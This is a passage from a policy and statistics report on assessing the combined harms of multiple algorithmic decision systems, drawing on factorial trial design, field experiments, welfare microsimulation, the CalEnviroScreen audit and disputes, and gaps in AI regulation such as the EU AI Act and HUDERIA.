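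Deliberately exposing tenants to a system known to cause evictions would be unethical. Organisations can still randomise when they are introducing software whose effects nobody knows, or when they can't introduce it in every office at once. They could also randomise a remedy, such as having a person review every automated refusal.

### Why interactions take so many people

Suppose a trial divides N people equally among the four groups, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ in each. To estimate the average effect of A, researchers compare the half of the people who faced A with the half who did not. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

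√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To estimate the interaction, they subtract the effect of A without B from its effect with B. That uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the people:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The estimate of the interaction is thus twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average effect. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, and detecting an interaction half as large takes sixteen times as many. This derivation comes from Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The figures in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* follow the same pattern. When the average effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 people to detect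 an interaction twice that size and 10,624 to detect an interaction half that size.

The multiples depend on how researchers define the effect of A. If they define it as A's effect when B is absent, they can use only half the sample to estimate it, and an interaction of equal size takes only twice as many people. Some texts state that a factorial trial measures interactions as precisely as average effects, because the statistician Frank Yates, who helped develop these designs in the 1930s, defined the interaction as half the difference. That definition halves both the quantity and its uncertainty, so it doesn't change the number of people needed.

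In the eviction trial, the average effect of A is three points and the interaction is two. To have an 80% chance of detecting each at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 1,800 people for the average effect and 16,000 for the interaction. It would need roughly 92,000 to show that 10% is truly below the multiplicative prediction of 12%.

Smaller trials can miss an interaction between two AI systems or exaggerate it. Gelman calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, so finding no significant interaction is poor evidence that the systems' effects simply add up. When such a trial does detect the interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too high. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, researchers generally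 cannot design one trial that both tests two treatments efficiently and measures their interaction well, so they should choose between these aims beforehand.

### Two field experiments

The best randomised evidence on an algorithm's effect on people's lives comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a county in Colorado where teams of social workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the predicted risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams could see the scores for a random set of households. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children.

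Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before, but chose them better. An assessor who counted only the software's errors would have missed this benefit.

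Hospital records made the finding much more convincing. A child protection agency confirms maltreatment only in families it investigates, so a tool that redirects investigations can change the number of confirmed cases without changing how many children are harmed. Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records, which also let them follow families who moved to another county.

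Grimon and Mills's trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that did not. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, so they estimated how it would have performed and concluded that staff with the tool would probably have done better. The 21% reduction comes from the comparison between teams, so a county could not use it to justify replacing its staff with the score.

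In the Colorado trial, households kept their assignment if someone reported them again. In a similar trial elsewhere, researchers randomised by team and day, so a family could face the tool one month and not the next. Any study of cumulative harm needs to keep people in the same group, as the Colorado trial did, because the same people return to the same systems. But the Colorado trial tested only one tool, so its data cannot show whether the tool worked differently for families who were also dealing with another system, such as an automated benefits cut.

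Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed several systems at once in a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Around the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either the ordinary rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives, which were meant to reduce hostility between the parties or add reliable news. After up to six months, people with altered feeds scored on average 0.027 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarisation. The researchers found no effect on well-being.

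Each person in those groups had all three platforms altered together, so the experiment measured a joint effect but could not separate each platform's contribution. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 and on Reddit by 0.2. Some people may have moved from Facebook to X, or they may have responded to each platform separately. Finding out would have required eight groups, one for every combination of altered and unaltered platforms, and many more people. The rule of sixteen suggests that detecting an interaction half as large as the small effect the experiment found would take a sample of around 150,000.

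### When one person's loss is another's gain

Trials usually rest on the assumption that treating one person does not affect anyone else, which is false in hiring. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, and researchers use a harsh screening model on a random half of them. In the screened half, 40 people find work, compared with 60 in the other half, so the model seems to reduce employment by 20 percentage points. But the jobs that screened applicants lost went to the others. If the model screened everyone, 100 people would still find work.

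To find out whether a hiring model changes total employment or only moves jobs between people, researchers can randomise whole cities or labour markets and compare the totals. They can also have the model screen a larger share of applicants in some cities than in others. If unscreened applicants do better where the model screens more of their rivals, jobs are moving between people. Total employment may stay the same while one group loses jobs, so these studies should also record who went without work.

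When a fraud model wrongly stops a benefit payment, nobody else receives that payment, so displacement matters less. On social media, spillovers may enlarge an effect. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarisation further, because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. Their experiment could not test this.

### Staggered launches and cutoffs

Where nobody has run a trial, researchers look for chance differences in timing or geography that approximate one. When a system reaches some counties before others, they can compare the change in outcomes between early and late counties. The same method can measure an interaction between two systems if their launch dates differ. Suppose that over two years the eviction rate rises by 0.5 percentage points in counties with neither system, 1.5 with A only, 2 with B only and 4 with both. After subtracting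 the background rise of 0.5, A added 1 point, B added 1.5 and the two together added 3.5, which is one point more than the 2.5 expected under the additive null.

This comparison works only if the four sets of counties would have followed the same trend without the systems. An agency that buys software to save money may cut staff at the same time, as Michigan did with MiDAS, and the cuts may cause some of the harm.

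Researchers can use timing to separate the effects of several policies only if the policies start at different times. In England, Scotland and Wales, three welfare reforms began in April 2013: a cap on total benefits, a cut in housing benefit for social tenants with spare bedrooms, and a new assessment for disability payments. Nobody could separate their effects by timing alone. In Northern Ireland, the cap began in May 2016, the disability assessment in June 2016 and the housing benefit cut in February 2017, according to a cumulative impact assessment that the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission (NIHRC) published in 2019. Those dates would help researchers separate the effects, but the Northern Irish government compensated many households for the cap and the housing benefit cut, so the measured effects would be too small.

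Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a score threshold. An applicant whom pymetrics scores at 0.49 is probably much like one it scores at 0.51, but only the second gets a recommendation. Comparing their later earnings would show how a recommendation affects earnings for people near the threshold, though not for anyone else. Joint effects are harder to measure this way, because if 5% of people are near each of two unrelated thresholds, only 0.25% are near both.

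Grimon and Mills summarise earlier natural experiments on algorithmic decisions. Some researchers used thresholds to measure a tool's effect at its cutoff. Others compared child protection decisions before and after a tool was introduced, and found smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare.

Linked government records can supply far more people than a trial, but the group facing both systems may still be small. The formula in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows why this matters:

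Variance of the interaction = σ₁₁²/n₁₁ + σ₁₀²/n₁₀ + σ₀₁²/n₀₁ + σ₀₀²/n₀₀

Each n is the number of people in one of the four groups. If only 500 tenants face both A and B, the first term alone gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Even with millions of tenants in the other groups, the smallest interaction a study could reliably detect would be almost four points, twice the size of the one in the example.

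### Regressions for mixtures

Environmental epidemiologists measure many chemicals in each person's blood or urine and look for a relationship between the mixture and health, often without a trial or a convenient launch date. Ordinary regression works poorly when people with a lot of one chemical tend to have a lot of the others, so statisticians have developed several alternatives. An AI version, which is only a proposal here, would replace the chemical measurements with each person's yearly counts of hiring screens, tenant checks and fraud checks.

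In weighted quantile sum regression, analysts first sort people into quarters on each exposure and score them from 0 to 3. They then combine the scores into one index:

Index = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Here q is a person's score on an exposure, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Analysts estimate the weights by fitting the model to many random resamples of one part of the data, then use the other part to estimate how much the outcome changes when the index rises by one. The weights indicate which exposures contribute most. In the standard version, all the exposures must push the outcome in the same direction, so a program that finds benefits people haven't claimed would get a weight near zero in an index of harm, even if it helped them a lot.

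Quantile g-computation drops that restriction. Analysts estimate a separate coefficient for each exposure and add them up, which gives the expected change in the outcome if every exposure rose by one quartile at once. If the coefficients for days of lost income were 3 for hiring screens, 2 for tenant checks and −1 for the benefit finder, the joint effect would be 4 more days of lost income. Analysts can include interactions but must specify which ones.

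Bayesian kernel machine regression is the most flexible of the three. Analysts use it to estimate the expected outcome for any combination of exposures, assuming that people with similar combinations should have similar outcomes. They can then see, for example, whether tenant checks are worse for people who also face many fraud checks, without having specified that interaction beforehand. The computation becomes very slow with large samples, which would be a problem for linked records on millions of people.

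Correlation between exposures affects all three methods, but it harms some estimates more than others. In a simple regression with two exposures on the same scale, a correlation of 0.9 makes the standard error of each separate effect about 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation, but makes the standard error of their combined effect 27% smaller. An assessor might therefore learn that hiring screens and tenant checks together lengthen unemployment without learning which is responsible. In a weighted quantile sum, the weight can shift from one exposure to the other between samples. The kernel method splits the evidence between them, so analysts often treat them as a group instead.

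High correlation between two exposures reduces the reliability of interaction estimates most, because they require people who have a lot of one exposure and little of the other, who are rare. The kernel method will still fit a surface where there are few such people, but its shape there comes largely from the analyst's assumptions about smoothness.

None of these methods removes confounding. Most people who go through many hiring screens in a year are unemployed, so a regression could easily make the screens look like the cause of unemployment when they are its result. Missing data also limit pollution research. Solomon, Faust and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Integrating Environmental Justice into Public Health* that numerical assessment was often impractical or impossible, partly because data on interactions between stressors were unavailable. For AI, mixture regressions would be better for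 choosing which combinations of systems to test than for proving that those combinations do harm.

### Simulating every household

Another method is microsimulation, in which analysts write down the rules that determine people's incomes, apply them to a large sample of real households, and then change the rules. British researchers have used it to answer a question very similar to the one about AI systems.

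The UK government's Welfare Reform Act of 2012 changed many benefits at once, and officials assessed each change separately. *The "cumulative impact" problem in social welfare* (Meers, 2022) counts nineteen such assessments. A minister told Parliament that a combined one would be "so complex and subject to so many variables that it would be meaningless". Outside researchers have nonetheless produced combined assessments. Jonathan Portes and Howard Reed produced the best known in 2018 for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and Reed and others adapted its methods for the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission a year later.

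For Northern Ireland, the analysts proceeded as follows:

1. They pooled five years of a government survey to get 9,615 households, with details such as income, rent, children and disabilities.
2. They calculated each household's net income in the 2021–22 tax year as if the rules of 2010 had stayed in force, with normal increases for inflation.
3. They calculated it again with the reforms to taxes, benefits and the minimum wage.
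4. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences by income, family type, disability, sex and age, giving each household a weight so that the sample resembled the population.

A smaller survey of household spending supplied the effect of taxes such as VAT.

The losses fell heavily on a few groups. Lone parents in Northern Ireland lost about £2,250 a year on average, almost 10% of their net income, and households with a disabled child lost about £2,000. Households with incomes somewhat above the middle gained. Across the UK, the poorest fifth lost around 10% of their income while the richest three tenths lost roughly nothing (Reed 2020, *The Distributional Impact of Tax and Social Security Reforms in the UK*). The 2018 assessment also projected that 1.5 million more children would be in poverty by 2021–22, and that the poverty rate among children of lone parents would rise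 from 37% to over 62% (PoliticsHome, *1.5 million extra children in poverty by 2021/22*).

Simulation is well suited to studying interactions because analysts can run the same household through every version of the rules. They can then calculate an interaction between two rules directly and do not need sixteen times the sample. In a real case that Meers describes, the government raised housing benefit for private tenants during the pandemic, but many families in expensive areas gained nothing because the cap on total benefits took the increase away.

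Suppose a family gets £420 a week in benefits and the cap is £440. A rise of £40 alone would bring the family to £460, and the cap alone would change nothing, so the additive null predicts a gain of £40. Together they bring the family to £440, a gain of only £20. An analyst who applies the rise first will attribute a gain of £40 to the rise and a loss of £20 to the cap. One who applies the cap first will attribute a gain of £20 to the rise and no effect to the cap. The total is the same in either order. The NIHRC's analysts measured the effect of Universal Credit, which merges several older benefits, after all the other benefit reforms, so its share of the total partly reflects that order.

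The results also depend on assumptions about how people behave. The model was static, so nobody in it changed jobs or moved house in response to the reforms. Universal Credit appeared to raise the incomes of the poorest tenth by about £800 a year, largely because the analysts expected more people to claim everything they were entitled to.

The new disability payment was harder still to model, because it depends on an assessor's judgement of each claimant. In the 2018 work, Portes and Reed assumed that it would cut spending by about 5%. A year later, the NIHRC's analysts used newer official estimates and assumed an increase of at least 15%. They left out most of the effect of benefit sanctions, because the survey did not record who had received one. Both gaps would be a problem for a similar study of AI systems, because many of these systems make judgements about individuals or cause payments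 to stop suddenly.

### What an AI version would need

A simulation of AI systems would start from similar survey data and add information on job applications, tenancies, savings and earlier refusals. The data would have to follow the same households over time. The British surveys interview new households each year, so analysts could not model a tax credit rule that depended on the previous year's income.

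The analysts would then need a working version of each system. They can often reconstruct benefits rules from the law, but for a hiring model they would need the vendor to run it on the sample, much as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics applicants. Otherwise they would have to use published error rates and guess how much the errors overlap. They would also need to know how often staff follow each system's output.

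The hardest input to estimate is the consequences of the systems' decisions. The British analysts could stop at net income, which they could calculate from the rules. The rules can't be used to calculate how likely a family is to lose its home after three weeks without food assistance, or how much more likely that is if its car insurer has just raised its premium. Those figures would have to come from trials, natural experiments or linked records, and their uncertainty would carry over into the simulation's results. Analysts should therefore run the simulation with a range of values and publish the range of results.

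They would also have to let events affect one another. A static model could add up the costs of a stopped payment and a higher premium, but it could not follow a chain like the warehouse worker's. A simulation that moves forward week by week could include such links, along with appeal deadlines and dwindling savings. To measure the interactions among four systems, analysts would run every household through all 16 combinations of systems switched on and off, replacing each switched-off system with human decisions or other software.

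## How can a cumulative assessment be shown to be valid?

Suppose an assessor ranks a state's districts by AI burden, and officials send extra legal aid to the top quarter. A tenants' group in a district just below the cutoff could object in any of four ways:

- The index leaves out software that harms people in the district, such as shift-scheduling programs.
- Districts with high scores have no more evictions or hunger than districts with low scores.
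- An equally reasonable formula would put the district in the top quarter.
- The legal aid doesn't help the people who receive it.

Each objection challenges a different claim, and evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, an alphabetical ranking of districts would be perfectly stable but meaningless, and a ranking by poverty would probably predict evictions well without measuring AI.

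### What the indicators leave out

According to a 2024 National Academies report, US agencies and other organisations were using more than 35 tools for mapping environmental justice by summer 2023, and results can differ a great deal between tools. The report describes an Urban Institute comparison of 31 tools. More than half measured air and water quality, but fewer covered extreme heat, flooding or toxic chemicals. Scarce data on rural and tribal communities also biased the tools towards urban areas. San Francisco officials see the opposite bias in CalEnviroScreen. They objected in letters about the draft of version 5.0 that the tool counts only farm pesticides, although Californians use at least half of all pesticides in urban areas (City and County of San Francisco, 2026).

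Statistics alone can't determine what belongs in an index. The National Academies cite a review of 11 states' policies that describes the methods for measuring cumulative impacts and setting thresholds as inherently subjective, and concludes that affected communities need to take part in choosing them.

To check the coverage of an AI index, an assessor could ask 100 residents which decisions about work, housing and benefits had harmed them in the past year, without first showing them the indicators. The assessor would then find out which of those decisions involved software. If 30 of the residents had been harmed by a kind of system that no indicator covers, the index would have a serious gap, even if its formula worked well.

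### An audit of CalEnviroScreen

*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much CalEnviroScreen's results depend on choices its makers could reasonably have made differently. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2023 as *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*.

They first rebuilt version 4.0 from its documentation and public data on 8,035 census tracts. Their copy reproduced every designation of a tract as disadvantaged, which at the time mainly meant a score in the top quarter. Then they varied three choices:

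- whether to use percentiles or standard scores, which give a tract's distance from the average in standard deviations;
- whether to multiply pollution burden by population characteristics or average the two;
- whether to keep the original health indicators or add others, such as survey data on chronic lung disease, kidney disease and cancer.

These choices give eight possible models. About 16.1% of all tracts, or nearly 1,300, would change designation under at least one of them. The table shows this result beside those of narrower tests.

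| Change to the model | Share of all tracts that change designation |
|---|---|
| Social and economic data for smaller areas | 1.9% |
| Standard scores instead of percentiles | 5.3% |
| One of the four components removed | 7.4% to 16.9%, depending on the component |
| All eight combinations of the three choices | 16.1% |

The top quarter stays the same size, so every tract that enters it pushes another out. Switching to standard scores alone would therefore remove about 11% of the designated tracts.

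The alternatives are plausible, and choosing one can change how tracts rank. A tract that scored 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population missed the cutoff, while one that scored 6.5 and 6.1 reached it. Multiplying each tract's scores gives almost identical results, 39.6 and 39.7, but averaging them would put the first tract clearly ahead.

The results were least stable around the 75th percentile, the cutoff for funding. A tract there could move within a range of 44 percentile ranks depending on which plausible model was used, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. The tool is therefore much better for identifying the most burdened tracts than for deciding which tracts just qualify.

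Huynh and colleagues compared tracts just above and just below the cutoff and estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). Across 2,007 tracts this came to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million per tract. The total depends on the assumption that designation has a similar effect on tracts well above the cutoff. It is also based on version 3.0 of the tool, because too few projects had yet received money under version 4.0.

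Even an apparent improvement can take money from a disadvantaged group. Adding cancer and other illnesses gives a fuller picture of health, but it reduces the influence of low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants. Some tracts with large Black populations would therefore lose their designation. Measuring respiratory health with survey data on chronic lung disease would designate more tracts where at least 30% of residents are foreign-born, because some immigrant groups are less likely to use the emergency rooms that supply the asthma data.

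Huynh and colleagues also searched for settings that would favour a political party. By changing the weights, health indicators and formula, they could raise the number of designated tracts in one party's areas by up to 39% or cut it by up to 34%. A motivated official could do the same, though the study doesn't show that anyone has.

The 16.1% figure measures disagreement between models, which the researchers used as a stand-in for uncertainty. It is not an error rate, because nobody has a true measure of burden to compare the scores with. Testing more alternatives could only increase the figure, and disagreement matters less if some of the models are clearly worse than others. But an agency that sets a strict cutoff should be able to explain why its own model is better than the alternatives.

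One remedy is to designate every tract that qualifies under any of several models. California already combined versions 3.0 and 4.0, which made designations 40.7% less sensitive to the choice of model. Adding the researchers' own alternative made them 71% less sensitive. Some of this gain comes simply from designating more tracts, since designating every tract would reduce the sensitivity to zero. The researchers estimate that one more model would add about 10% more tracts, which would have to share the same money. They also suggest tiered funding or a weighted lottery, so that a small difference in score would not by itself determine whether a tract gets funding.

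### The dispute over San Francisco

Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin reached the top quarter in the January 2026 draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 but not in the final version in July, according to CalMatters' *California's pollution ranking tool just dropped Bay Area neighborhoods—and their funding* (2026). Officials had added newer data and corrected some errors. One Chinatown tract finished at the 74.5th percentile, half a point below the cutoff.

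Benjamin Huynh, who led the audit, told CalMatters that composite scores are for exploring data and that people are not supposed to base decisions on them. OEHHA spokeswoman Amy Gilson replied that the current model supports broad applicability, transparency and fairness. OEHHA accepts that a community with serious local problems can score low because the tool compares places across the whole state, so it advises officials to use local data and residents' knowledge alongside the scores. It declined to change the weights or structure for version 5.0, saying that such changes need longer research and consultation.

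This defence works better for a screening tool than for a funding cutoff. An official who uses the map to decide where to look more closely can correct a misleading score, but a tract that falls half a point short can lose priority for funding before anyone checks its score. San Francisco's environment department lost a grant for urban greening largely because many of the tracts it would have served were not on the state's list, according to Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods*.

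The city wants the state to give more weight to densely populated tracts, where one source of pollution can reach more people. Álvaro Alvarado, who oversees the program at OEHHA, said this would disadvantage rural areas, even if they were more polluted. He also opposed replacing statewide data with better local data, because "the more affluent communities are going to have the most data". That is a real danger, but a statewide source can be less accurate in some places than in others. The tool estimates fine-particle pollution at about 8.1 micrograms per cubic metre throughout San Francisco, based mainly on one monitoring station. The city cites a study that found an average of 11.6, though the two figures may not cover the same period.

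CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026*, published in September 2026, kept the top quarter as the main criterion. That covers 2,259 tracts, according to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*. Another nine qualified through high pollution scores, and 436, about one in six of all designated tracts, qualified because they overlap with tracts on the 2022 list.

Brightline Defense, a San Francisco environmental justice group, had asked the state to widen the cutoff to 35% and to include tracts that qualified under version 3.0. Sarah Izant of CalEPA objected that the older data were outdated and that a longer list would leave less money for the communities with the greatest need. Inside Climate News reports that combining the last three versions would make the tool 71% less sensitive to small changes, but that figure comes from adding the researchers' alternative model,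 so adding version 3.0 might not have the same effect.

### What residents noticed at Hunters Point

The sharpest argument was over one tract in the Bayview-Hunters Point area. The tract fell from the 83rd percentile in version 4.0 to the 43rd in the draft of 5.0. The area contains a former naval shipyard with radioactive and chemical contamination, which has been a federal Superfund site, one of the country's priorities for cleanup, since 1989.

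In *Public Comment on Draft CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (2026), local representatives on the Bayview Hunters Point/Southeast San Francisco AB 617 Community Steering Committee examined the figures behind the fall. They pointed out that the tract's percentile for diesel pollution had dropped from 99 to 11, and that its raw score for hazardous waste had fallen by 78%. They suspected that the new diesel model cut off pollution too close to its source, and they did not believe that a change of method could explain the drop in the waste score.

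The steering committee was right that both indicators were wrong. OEHHA found that it had accidentally left out some sources of diesel emissions, including construction equipment, the tract's main source in version 4.0. A wrong address had also removed a large producer of hazardous waste from the tract. The committee had noticed the errors from outside the agency, but finding their causes required access to the agency's data.

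OEHHA corrected both errors, and the tract still ranked at only the 42nd percentile. The Bayview Hunters Point/Southeast San Francisco AB 617 Community Steering Committee's *Public Comment on the Preliminary 2026 SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026) gives two explanations, one of which is that contamination had closed much of the land, which kept down traffic and business activity. The tract was near the 99th percentile for cleanup sites but at the 2nd for small sources of toxic air pollution, and its overall pollution burden was at the 35th. An AI index could similarly underestimate harm to people who have stopped applying for jobs.

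The other explanation was that new residents had changed the averages. The tract's population had doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thinks wealthier people had probably moved into new housing. In a hypothetical tract where 600 long-term residents have a poverty rate of 30%, the arrival of 600 newcomers with a rate of 5% would lower the tract's rate to 17.5% without anyone becoming better off.

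More accurate data would not settle this part of the dispute. A low score may be correct for the tract's average resident and still be uninformative about someone who has lived beside the shipyard for forty years. The steering committee asked CalEPA to keep the site on the list for as long as it remains a Superfund site with restricted access, whatever its score. The final designation has no category for such sites, so the tract's listing depends on the rule that carries over places from the previous list.

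### When residents and data disagree

When someone says a score is wrong, the assessor needs to know what kind of disagreement it is. The table gives examples from San Francisco and possible AI equivalents.

| Cause of the disagreement | San Francisco example | Possible AI example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in the data | A wrong address for a producer of hazardous waste | An agency records stopped payments as voluntary withdrawals | Correct the error and look for it elsewhere |
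| A missing indicator | Mould and poor ventilation indoors | Shift-scheduling software | Publish local evidence beside the score |
| An average that hides a group | Wealthier newcomers at Hunters Point | Well-paid remote workers move into a poor district | Report long-term residents separately |
| Too small a sample | An unemployment rate of zero in Central Bayview | A survey reaches only ten food assistance recipients | Combine several years or report a range |
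| Different values | Whether contaminated sites should have half weight | Whether a false accusation is worse than a higher premium | Publish the ranking under both sets of weights |

The unemployment figure shows how easily a small sample can mislead. The draft ranked Central Bayview lowest in the state for unemployment but in the middle for poverty. If a tract's true unemployment rate were 5%, a survey of 50 workers there would find nobody unemployed about 8% of the time, which would happen often across thousands of tracts.

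Residents have a stake in the result because a designation can bring roughly $1 million, so an assessor should check their claims as carefully as any other evidence. Residents and the assessor could agree in advance on an observation that would settle a disputed claim. This might be a month of air monitor readings for diesel, or a review of 200 randomly chosen benefits files for an AI index.

Relying on complaints also means that well-organised communities will get their errors corrected while identical errors elsewhere remain. An assessor should therefore also check a random sample of places where nobody has complained.

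People can comment more usefully if they can see the consequences of each choice. The Center on Race, Poverty & the Environment (2026), writing about rural communities in California's Kern County, said it could not properly judge the state's options because it had too little information on how most of them would change the list. San Francisco was more open in making its own map of environmental justice communities. According to the City and County of San Francisco, planners started from CalEnviroScreen 4.0, added local data and refined the result through public consultation.

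### Testing scores against outcomes

A stable index that residents recognise could still fail to predict harm. An assessor could check whether people in high-scoring places are ill or lose their homes more often, but many indices already contain the outcomes an assessor would want to predict. The Biden administration's federal tool, for example, uses asthma, diabetes, heart disease and life expectancy, according to the National Academies. Comparing its results with life expectancy would partly mean comparing life expectancy with itself.

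The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. If an index is the average of *k* unrelated indicators with equal spread, its correlation with each of them is

1/√k

An index of four uncorrelated indicators would therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with any one of them, and an index of ten would have a correlation of 0.32. An assessor should remove the outcome from the index before running the test.

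That does not remove the influence of poverty, which makes people more likely to fall ill or face eviction for many reasons. The illustrative AI burden index includes households without savings and renters who spend over half their income on rent, so it would probably predict evictions even if every AI system in the state were switched off.

Huynh and colleagues tested how well each CalEnviroScreen indicator, used alone, could predict which tracts were designated. Given one designated and one undesignated tract at random, the education indicator would identify the designated one 91% of the time. Pesticide use would do so 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pollution data may still matter for the remaining tracts, but an agency would need to show that they predict health better than education or poverty alone.

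The study of postmenopausal women that OEHHA cites supports one part of the formula, the link between poverty and the effects of pollution, but it does not test the final ranking.

San Francisco's public utility roughly checked the ranking against data from outside the tool. Over two years, ten of the city's 234 tracts accounted for almost 20% of unpaid electricity accounts at its CleanPowerSF program, nearly five times their share of tracts. Many of the ten had no disadvantaged designation, according to a letter from the City and County of San Francisco. The letter does not give the exact number or adjust for how many customers each tract has. Unpaid bills also measure financial strain rather than pollution. The finding is therefore better evidence against using the score to decide who gets an electricity discount, as the program's rules require, than against the score itself.

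### A proposed protocol for AI

The following protocol is a proposal, and its numerical limits are illustrative. An assessor should publish the limits before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

| Stage | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated data | Plant known effects in simulated households and try to recover them | The 95% intervals contain the true effect in under 93% of 1,000 runs, or the method finds an effect in over 7% of runs that have none |
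| 2. Varied choices | Rebuild the ranking under every reasonable combination of methods | More than 10% of selected districts drop out under any one alternative |
| 3. New data | Predict outcomes in a region or later year that played no part in building the index | Selected districts have no more evictions per 1,000 tenants than the others |
| 4. Simpler rivals | Compare the predictions with those from poverty alone and from each district's worst single-system score | The index is not clearly better than both |
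| 5. Negative controls | Test the AI burden score against outcomes that AI could not have affected | The association is about as strong as it is with the real outcome |

**Simulated data.** Simulation is the only stage at which the assessor knows the right answer. Suppose that in two simulated districts, 100 of every 1,000 adults have a benefit payment stopped and 100 are refused a flat. In one district the same 100 people suffer both, and in the other nobody does. If the simulation makes a second loss more damaging than the first, the first district suffers more harm. An index built only from district rates would score the two equally and fail, whereas the illustrative AI index could pass if it included the proposed indicator for overlapping decisions. Someone outside the team should set the simulated effects, because analysts who know the answer may tune their method to find it. Passing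 shows only that the method would work on real households if they behaved like the simulated ones.

**Varied choices.** The table applies four methods to the adverse decisions in the invented districts A, B and C.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75 | 77 | 64 |
| Stopped benefit payments count three times | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Car insurance left out | 82 | 72 | 72 |
| Highest single percentile | 92 | 95 | 80 |

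If officials can help two districts, A gets help under every method, but whether B or C gets the other place depends on the method. The assessor should report A's place as secure and the other as uncertain. Switching to standard scores would alone have made CalEnviroScreen 4.0 narrowly fail the 10% limit. An index that fails this test may still be good enough to identify the very worst districts.

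The assessor should test the index on a whole region held back when building it, rather than on scattered districts, because neighbouring districts share landlords, employers and benefits offices. Data from a later year provide a harder test, since vendors may have retrained their models by then. Failure on that test could mean that the index is out of date and needs rebuilding. The assessor should also run the test before the ranking guides any spending. If legal aid goes to the highest-scoring districts and prevents evictions there, the index will seem inaccurate even if its predictions were sound.

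A cumulative index should predict harm better than simpler measures do. Suppose a state has 100 districts with equal numbers of tenants, and each method is used to select 20. The districts chosen by the index have 38% of the next year's evictions, compared with 36% for those chosen by poverty rate alone and 33% for those chosen by the worst single-system score. If the 95% interval for the index's two-point lead over poverty runs from −1 to 5, the index has failed this test. Officials could then choose districts by poverty rate and save the cost of collecting AI data. The systems could still be harmful, because their harms might fall on the poorest districts. The separate indicators could still help officials decide which system to repair.

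**Negative controls.** A good control, such as evictions from before the systems arrived, has the same other causes as the real outcome but cannot be a result of AI. Suppose that, among districts with similar poverty, every ten extra points of AI burden go with 3 more evictions per 1,000 tenants today. If the same ten points also go with 2.5 more evictions per 1,000 in a year before any of the systems existed, most of the association must have another cause. Perhaps landlords adopted tenant scores first where evictions were already common. The assessor should use only the AI burden half of the score for this test, because the vulnerability half measures savings, which earlier evictions may have used up.

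### Whether the decisions help

An index could pass all five stages and still direct money to a program that doesn't work. The audit of CalEnviroScreen measured how much money designation brought to a tract, not whether residents became healthier. Researchers could test this using the same cutoff, by comparing later hospital admissions in tracts just above and just below it.

To test an AI index, researchers would compare evictions in districts that narrowly qualified for legal aid with evictions in districts that narrowly missed it. But a state with 100 districts might have only ten close to the cutoff, so researchers would probably have to pool results from several states or years to detect a benefit of realistic size.

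## Who could require such assessments, and who answers for a joint harm?

None of the main AI laws requires anyone to assess the combined effect of systems that different organisations run. Each duty falls on a single organisation, and most cover only that organisation's own product.

| Duty | Who must act | What they must find out about other organisations' systems |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guidance | No one, but the team behind a system can choose to follow it | Whether their system adds to harm from systems with similar purposes or impacts |
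| Fundamental rights impact assessment, EU AI Act | One deployer, the organisation that uses a system | Nothing |
| Systemic-risk duties, EU AI Act | One provider, the company that supplies a very capable general-purpose model | Nothing about unrelated systems |
| Local Law 144, New York City | One employer or employment agency | Nothing |
| SB 53, California | One developer of very large models | Nothing |

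The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) comes closest to requiring such assessments. It keeps the Turing Institute's question about systems that work in tandem and serve similar purposes, and adds one about wider harm in combination with systems "that may have similar impacts". The second question could cover a tenant score and a hiring tool that both push people out of a city, although its examples are the environment and public health.

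The order of the steps weakens these questions. A team starts with a preliminary analysis and can stop there if the impacts look insignificant or unlikely. The questions about other systems come later, so a team whose system does only a little harm may never reach them, even though cumulative harm can consist entirely of such small contributions.

### The EU AI Act

Some deployers in the EU will have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on a European Commission website, lists what they must describe:

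- how they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks to those groups;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

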